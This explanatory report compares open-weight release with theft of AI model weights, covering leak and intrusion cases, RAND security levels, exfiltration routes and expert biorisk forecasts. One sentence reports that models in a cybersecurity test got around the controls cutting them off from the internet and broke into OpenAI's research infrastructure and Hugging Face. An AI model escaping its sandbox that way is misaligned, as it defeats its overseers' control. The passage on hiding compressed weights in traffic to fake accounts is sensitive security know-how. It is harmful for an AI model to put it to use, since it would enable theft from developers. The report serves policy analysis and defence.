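For biological weapons, a model provides only advice, which did not measurably help more novices finish in the laboratory trial. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack. The image precedent therefore gives little reason to expect a wave of biological attacks after a release, but it offers little reassurance because a single successful attack could do far more harm than any number of images.

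Altered models spread in the same way whatever kind of harm they enable. After Stable Diffusion's release, a few skilled people changed the model, shared the results and built tools for everyone else. Repositories took years to react. Altered language models have spread in the same way. This history is good evidence that safeguards in released weights won't hold and that later, safer versions won't displace earlier ones.

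The image-generation case is much weaker evidence about the number of catastrophes. Suppose that a million people a year want to make abusive images, that anyone with a usable model succeeds, and that a closed model's safeguards stop 95% of them. Releasing the weights raises the number who succeed from 50,000 to 1 million, which hotlines and journalists would notice within weeks. In the worked example, release also multiplies the expected number of catastrophic attacks by 20, but only from 0.05 to 1.0 a year. It could take years to detect that increase from the number of attacks alone.

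## Stolen weights

In October 2022, someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, and copied the source code and weights of an image model. NovelAI had adapted the model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had chosen to publish that August. The stolen files spread over file-sharing networks within days, and hobbyists built many later models on them.

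### Leaks by people who had access

Two language models seem to have leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, which an employee of an early customer had leaked in compressed form.

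*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, cites both cases and counts at least one as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Neither leak mattered for long. Meta published Llama 2, a better model, in July 2023, so the LLaMA leak brought public access forward by a little over four months.

Employees have also stolen AI secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese companies. Such files can help a rival build models, but unlike weights, they can't be run as a model.

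These cases are consistent with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. Their review covers general-purpose models, which excludes NovelAI's specialised image model. LLaMA and miqu were leaked by people who probably had permission to hold the files.

### Intrusions in 2026

News reports often describe any break-in at an AI company as a stolen or leaked model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using the model the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location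 using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group could use the model but did not get its weights. Its requests still ran on machines that Anthropic or its contractor could switch off, although the group still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His claim about China is a guess, and it also concerns use of the model rather than possession of its weights.

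In October the startup Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's DOGE office, got further into Anthropic itself. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. They reached meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced models.

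Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had not accessed model weights or the code of its AI systems. It said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the result and breaking its bug bounty rules. Both companies have an interest in their own version of events, and Cathedral sells security tools. Alex Stamos, a security executive whom the Post asked to review Cathedral's draft report, considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

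According to OpenAI, in July 2026 models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into the company's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. The models were trying to solve the test, not to steal weights, but a human attacker could have used the same kind of weakness.

| Case | How it happened | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Break-in | Weights, soon public |
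| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone shared files meant for approved researchers | Weights, soon public |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee shared a copy | Compressed weights of an older model, soon public |
| Google, 2022–2023 | An employee copied files | Chip and software secrets |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed address | Use of the model |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Flaws in suppliers' software | Business records and staff chats |

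An estimate should count only the first three as losses of weights. The Mythos case belongs with stolen accounts and other failures of vetted access. The October intrusion shows a risk of theft, because an attacker could learn from staff chats who works with the weights and which systems hold them.

### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to stealing them. Some are ordinary, such as tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, or reading the signals that electronic equipment gives off. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority somewhere. Eight are probably beyond criminals and other less capable attackers but feasible for capable states, so a company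 that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

Strong protection against one method of theft doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Even if a developer guards its main copy of the weights well, an attacker could steal a researcher's copy from a less secure system. Large developers need copies in several places for uses such as training, research and serving customers.

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major danger, but disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people allowed to access them fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that states are trying to recruit employees at American AI companies and to place people there through deceptive applications for remote jobs. Ordinary background checks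 may not detect them.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. A password is only a few bytes, but Kimi K3's files take up 1,561 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer's equipment limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, it takes 145 days, which gives the developer time to notice the theft.

Compression weakens this protection. At one megabit per second, the 594-gigabyte version of Kimi K3 that Runpod describes would take 55 days to transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that runs the model. The attacker creates fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them, so the stolen data looks like normal traffic. A thief can accept slow decompression or some loss of accuracy that a paying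 customer wouldn't. RAND's experts were sharply divided over limits on outgoing data. Some called them an extremely useful defence that does little harm to normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to normal use.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted its recommendations into five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

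| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
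| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much a state wants the weights. SL4 covers operations that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the handful they care about most. A model can therefore need better security simply because it has become more valuable. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted in April 2026 that Mythos had significantly raised the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights.

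RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A developer can isolate a model it is only storing, but a model that serves customers has to exchange data with the outside world. RAND recommended developing special hardware for this and expected reaching SL5 to require help from national security agencies.

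The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured success rates. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some believed SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The assessment also predates AI agents that can carry out much of an intrusion. Such agents may let a criminal group attempt attacks that used to require a state's staff, so a developer that met SL3 in 2024 may need stronger security today to stop the same group.

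### What developers have promised

Several developers' safety policies set security levels according to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which uses RAND's scale, recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 is low for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which dominate estimates of catastrophic misuse. RAND points out that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Google's actual security may exceed its recommendation.

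Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard required two people to approve access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes practices such as layered defences and restricted access rather than setting a RAND security level. For a model that reaches its highest risk category, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards and security.

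These commitments largely exclude attacks by the most capable states, at least for models below the highest risk categories. Bengio and colleagues describe developers' commitments as uneven and doubt that data centres could withstand the strongest attackers. The October intrusion is consistent with that doubt but doesn't prove it. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier, but its attempts against Anthropic's own software failed and it had no known access to the weights.

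An estimate can reasonably assume that leading developers can stop most criminals from stealing their weights, and that a leading state would have a substantial chance of success if it made theft a top priority. The evidence doesn't support a precise yearly probability of theft, since it is consistent with both a few per cent and a few tens of per cent.

### Theft compared with release

| | Deliberate release | Public leak | Theft by a state that keeps the copy |
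|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | The developer decides | Uncertain, apparently low | Uncertain, perhaps substantial |
| **Who gets the weights** | Everyone | Everyone | One capable organisation |
| **Lead over open models** | Usually small | Often months | Often months |
| **Who knows** | Everyone, often with notice | Everyone, without notice | Perhaps only the thief |

The public record is better evidence about leaks than about secret thefts. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, nobody is known to have published the stolen weights of a leading closed model. If the chance of such a leak were 50% each year, the chance of four years without one would be about 6%. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would be about 66%.

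A secret theft could easily have happened in the same period. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 10% chance that the public would learn of such a theft, then the absence of any report lowers the estimated chance of a theft only from 20% to about 18%.

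A state can also raise its chance of stealing the weights by trying repeatedly. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. If each operation independently has a 5% chance, ten of them have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

Anyone can obtain weights that are released or leaked, while a state that steals weights and doesn't share them adds only one attacker, though one with money, hardware and staff. RAND considers misuse of stolen weights eminently feasible, since a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, some of which it may be able to infer from the weights.

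A thief who takes the best closed model is usually months ahead of anyone using open weights. If Mythos Preview had leaked on the day Anthropic announced it, that lead would have lasted about four and a half months, until GLM-5.3's release. A thief could also take an unreleased model, which might be further ahead. Its developer might even have tested it and decided it was too dangerous to release.

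The lead also limits the damage. In the worked example, a public leak added 0.95 expected events over a full year. If an equally capable open model arrives after four and a half months, the leak adds about 0.36, because attackers would have had similar help from then on anyway. A private thief's advantage shrinks in the same way. To keep it, the thief has to steal again or learn how the developer builds its models. In a later report, RAND lists 44 ways to steal this know-how and considers it harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across many people and places.

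When a developer announces a release, security companies can study the model and software makers can speed up their fixes. A public leak gives less warning, but defenders can download the same files as attackers. After an undetected theft, defenders have no reason to act. The developer might keep treating the model as restricted and plan its release around a head start that defenders no longer have over the adversary who stole it.

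### Would a state use stolen weights for mass harm?

States that could steal a leading model already have skilled hackers, and some have had biological weapons programmes without AI. An enemy could also retaliate against their cities and economies, and a contagious disease could spread back to their own populations. So a state that steals a model may gain little ability to cause a catastrophe and have little wish to cause one. It seems more likely to use the model for espionage, military planning or helping its own AI industry.

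This objection is strong against estimates that treat a state like a terrorist group with better equipment. It is strongest in biology, where a state can hire the experts a model would replace. It is weaker for cyberattacks. The United States and its allies attributed WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive outbreaks of 2017, to states. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. Neither was a mass-casualty catastrophe, but the attackers plainly accepted harm far beyond any one target.

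Those attacks also show that a state can lose control of what it holds. Both used a US National Security Agency hacking tool that an unknown group had published in April 2017, about a month before WannaCry began. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A foreign agency that steals a model may guard it no better than the original developer did.

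If a state has a 10% chance of stealing a model, and then a 0.1% chance of using it for a catastrophic attack, the state's own attack adds 0.0001 expected events. A 20% chance that the stolen copy leaks to the public straight away adds about 0.007, or roughly 70 times as much, assuming an equally capable open model is released four and a half months after the theft. The same chance of a leak after three months adds about 0.0024, and after a year it adds almost nothing. The US National Security Agency reportedly had the hacking tool behind WannaCry for years before it leaked. A stolen model that took that long to leak would already be obsolete, so onward leaks matter only if they happen much sooner.

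A state can also deliberately give a model's weights to an allied government or to a proxy group that attacks on its behalf. The proxy may be more reckless than the state, and the state can deny involvement. A state that wants to keep control could instead run the model itself and let the proxy use it only through an interface. This would reduce the chance that the weights spread further, but not the chance of the attacks that the state wants.

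A state could also use stolen weights to help its own developers catch up. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through large-scale distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights. A company that had the weights could generate as many training examples as it liked without being blocked by a classifier or having its accounts banned. If that company publishes its models, a theft that first gave the weights to one recipient could result in everyone having a comparable model sooner.

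The most immediate loss from stolen weights may be the defenders' head start. A state that had stolen Mythos Preview at the start of Project Glasswing could have searched the same programs as the defenders and exploited any flaws it found first. Without publishing the model or attacking at random, it could have quietly broken into power companies and hospitals and kept that access for a later conflict, long after software makers had fixed the flaws it used to get in.

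## Expert forecasts and positions on which step decides the risk

Tests, threat reports and past cases leave the yearly number of catastrophes very uncertain, so researchers also ask experts to estimate it. Experts base their estimates partly on those same tests and cases, so treating the estimates as separate evidence counts some of the same information twice. But experts can also account for factors that no test covers, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic.

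### A survey on AI and epidemics

The main survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting world events. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a news report carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

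Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how the chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if companies and governments took certain precautions. These are the median answers of the experts:

| What the experts assumed | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 | Average gap between epidemics at that rate |
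|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | About 330 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast, not a forecast for a world without AI, so it includes whatever chance they gave to AI becoming more dangerous by 2028.

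In the last row, the most capable models have to stay closed, their developers protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% applies to all of these precautions together, so it doesn't show how much closed weights contribute. It does suggest a limit, because even if closed weights and their safeguards accounted for the whole reduction, releasing the weights would only triple the total risk. The estimate for strong safeguards against novices was a factor of 10 to 20. The difference comes mostly from the 0.3% risk that the experts expected anyway. After subtracting it, the precautions reduce the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a factor of almost ten.

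The forecasts covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so reducing the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

Neither legal requirement is in force in the United States. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre for science and international affairs, notes that American screening rules cover federally funded research but don't bind every private DNA supplier.

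### How well the forecasters did

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Experts who misjudged the speed of progress by that much may also be wrong about its consequences.

A second survey tested forecasters on practical help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before it was known. The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

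| Group | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial found no significant difference, so the virologists were closer on the ratio, which matters more for judging what a model adds. There were only 17 virologists, so their being closer on the ratio could easily be luck.

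Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory, so an analyst can't correct for these errors by raising or lowering every expert estimate.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance that a human-caused outbreak, whether deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% before participants learned the result of the trial and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

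Forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the result and each other's answers, perhaps because they were better informed or did not want to stand out.

The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. Experts in the first put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, but participants in that survey started with an estimate of 0.3%. The two surveys had mostly different participants, though the superforecasters in the first had given answers similar to the experts'. Experts may overreact to an imagined test score and then find the real one less alarming. The 1.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the present risk, even though AI has met the condition for it.

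Forecasters would raise their median forecast for 2028 to 0.7% if a later laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They didn't expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Antonia Juelich and others published on 15 October 2026, applies this method to cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

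Casper discussed the work in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds also appear in some AI laws, and they are a much lower bar than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Casper predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

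The prediction rules out an attack with a well-protected closed model, but an attack with a badly protected one would confirm it, as would an attack with released weights. For Casper, the dividing line is therefore whether safeguards work rather than whether weights are released, which agrees with the arithmetic of the worked example. Stolen weights do not fit neatly into either category.

It may be hard to tell whether the prediction came true. After an attack, any closed model that helped will look poorly safeguarded. A fair test needs a standard set before the attack, such as how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Investigators would also have to identify the model, which they have rarely done when attackers ran downloaded weights.

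A recent result suggests that many closed models could be poorly safeguarded. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electricity grid.

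Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biological, chemical and cyber misuse, so this doesn't contradict the red-team results in those fields. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warned earlier in 2026 that official testing agreements covered the same fields, and that there seemed to be no plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Carrying out a bombing also takes much more than a plan. Even so, an analyst can't assume that the best-known closed models withhold help with every kind of attack.

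### The case that release is decisive

Casper's argument about open weights starts from the premise that safeguards are weak when anyone can alter them. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had explicitly trained them to lack safeguards, and noted that new open models arrive every few weeks. The talk is subtitled "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable", a description of powerful open-weight models. A person can therefore think that release largely determines the risk without expecting anyone to stop it, and Casper is trying to make releases safer through research on filtering training data.

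Anthropic has acted on a similar view of control, withholding Mythos Preview from the public and later warning about GLM-5.3's weak safeguards.

Uncertainty about what a model can do strengthens the argument. Cirrone (2026) reported in *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that models were becoming so advanced that engineers don't always know everything the models can do. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can still respond if the model is closed, but not once the weights are public.

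The argument is most open to challenge in its assumption that closed models are well protected. The auditors' result, the use of Grok to undress real people in images and the 2025 espionage campaign all involved closed models. If the available closed models already give an attacker what the attack requires, releasing weights adds little risk. Supporters can answer that a developer can repair a closed model's safeguards, as Anthropic did within three weeks in June, but this applies only to developers that choose to make repairs.

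### The case that release adds little or helps defenders more

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk framework, have asked for evidence that a release adds to what attackers could already do. Kapoor also contributed to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which found that the scientific evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It recommended testing the risk more rigorously.

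Newer evidence both weakens and supports that conclusion. Mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks but not measurably in the laboratory. Anthropic considers the newer Mythos 5.1 a meaningful help in making known weapons. The 2024 conclusion was reasonable for the models of its time, but it can't be assumed to hold for those of late 2026.

Research on terrorism gives another reason to expect a small effect. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A group that prefers cheap, easy tools may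 try a free chatbot before an open model that needs eight data-centre chips. For such groups, a closed model's safeguards could matter more than the release of model weights. But hosting providers are making open models cheap and easy to use as well, so this may not last.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, makes the strongest case that wide access favours defence. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that:

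- defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it
- a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so AI gives it less than it gives defenders
- AI has been able to help with deception for years without revolutionising attackers' operations

Saxe wants closed models with strong hacking skills to be widely available, under monitoring, and wants American developers to publish the weights of stronger models. Saxe makes the second proposal mainly out of fear that, if most AI in democracies ran on Chinese models, software under Beijing's indirect control would be issuing commands on servers that run important services. Saxe concedes that stronger American open models would help some attackers in secret but considers dependence on China far more dangerous.

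This argument has several weaknesses. Saxe expected attackers to avoid closed models because developers would monitor and block them, but threat reports show attackers stealing keys and creating thousands of accounts to use these models. This misuse strengthens the case for monitoring closed models but makes it less safe to open them to everyone. Skilled teams may gain little from AI, but a model that can replace their skill enables people who have none. Having many defenders also doesn't help a hospital whose equipment never gets updates.

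Saxe wrote on 1 July, before the release of GLM-5.3 and Black October. Lambert, who partly revised a similar view after those events, thinks reports of overstretched emergency response teams look like "the system working". They could equally be an early sign that defenders are falling behind. The argument also doesn't apply to biology, which has no equivalent of a software patch.

### The case that the answer depends on ability and field

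A third view is that releasing a model's weights matters little until the model can give attackers help they lack, and matters a great deal after that. OpenAI applied this kind of threshold in biology when it released gpt-oss. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* assesses biological and cyber risks separately and treats open weights as a source of both risk and benefit, so the importance of release could differ between fields.

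This view best fits the contrast between GLM-5.3's nearly unaided attacks on Firefox and the laboratory trial. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to choose the right threshold and notice when a model crosses it. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute misjudged when AI would match the virologists. Matching them was also a doubtful threshold, since novices got no clear benefit in the laboratory from models of about the same period.

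Released weights make both errors harder to correct. Developers can train a published model further, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2. A model below the threshold at release may therefore be above it a few months later. Developers can leave a margin for this, but a very wide one would rule out many useful releases.

### How much weight theft deserves

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lists leaks to the public and theft by malicious actors among the ways AI developers could cause a catastrophe, and recommends state-of-the-art information security. One argument for giving theft as much attention as release is that a thief can take a model its developer considers too dangerous to offer to anyone, without warning defenders. Another is that theft can defeat a policy of keeping models closed, so anyone who thinks release decides the risk should also care a great deal about security.

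The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring developers to meet security standards for model weights.

In the worked example, releasing the weights openly added 95 times as many expected events as a 10% chance of private theft, so equal attention to release and theft doesn't imply that they contribute equally to the number of attacks. Theft would contribute as much as release only if the thief was very likely to attack, could do much more harm than other attackers, or soon lost control of the copy.

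### Commercial interests

Companies on every side earn money from the policy they prefer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so restrictions on open weights would remove cheaper rivals. OpenAI also publishes some weights, which gives it an interest in both approaches. Z.AI and Moonshot attract customers by publishing their weights. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and open models give it customers beyond the largest AI companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent supporter of open models. Staff of Mistral and Cohere, which both publish weights, contributed to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

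Claims that benefit whoever makes them should be checked, but the benefit alone is no reason to reject them. For example, government tests supported Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable. Claims that outsiders can't check, such as a developer's count of attacks it prevented, deserve less weight when they also help the developer's business.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

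Much of the dispute is about facts that better evidence could settle. A larger laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 would show whether novices now get practical help, and the forecasters have already said how they would react to the results. Records of how quickly organisations install security patches would test Saxe's confidence in defenders. Whether governments can slow the spread of open models is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer. Saxe thinks it would require the United States and China to cooperate more than they have on other matters, but the two governments have put the subject on their agenda, with talks on AI safety planned between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, written ahead of those talks, Hall describes the limits of safeguards that only a developer controls.

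Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose keeping the most capable models closed reduced the yearly chance of a terrible epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Some people would accept almost any inconvenience for that reduction, while others would object that a hospital, a small country or an independent researcher should not need a foreign company's permission to use an important technology.

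The sharpest of these disagreements is about power. If the best models stay closed, a handful of companies decide who may use them, and governments can overrule those companies, as the US government did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Publishing the weights takes that power from both, but it also gives dangerous abilities to people whom no one holds accountable. Saxe's worry about Chinese models is instead about which country's developers people depend on. The Center for AI Safety recommends public control of general-purpose AI, which would keep the weights closed without leaving the decisions to private companies. People who distrust their own government may find public control no more reassuring than control by Anthropic or OpenAI.
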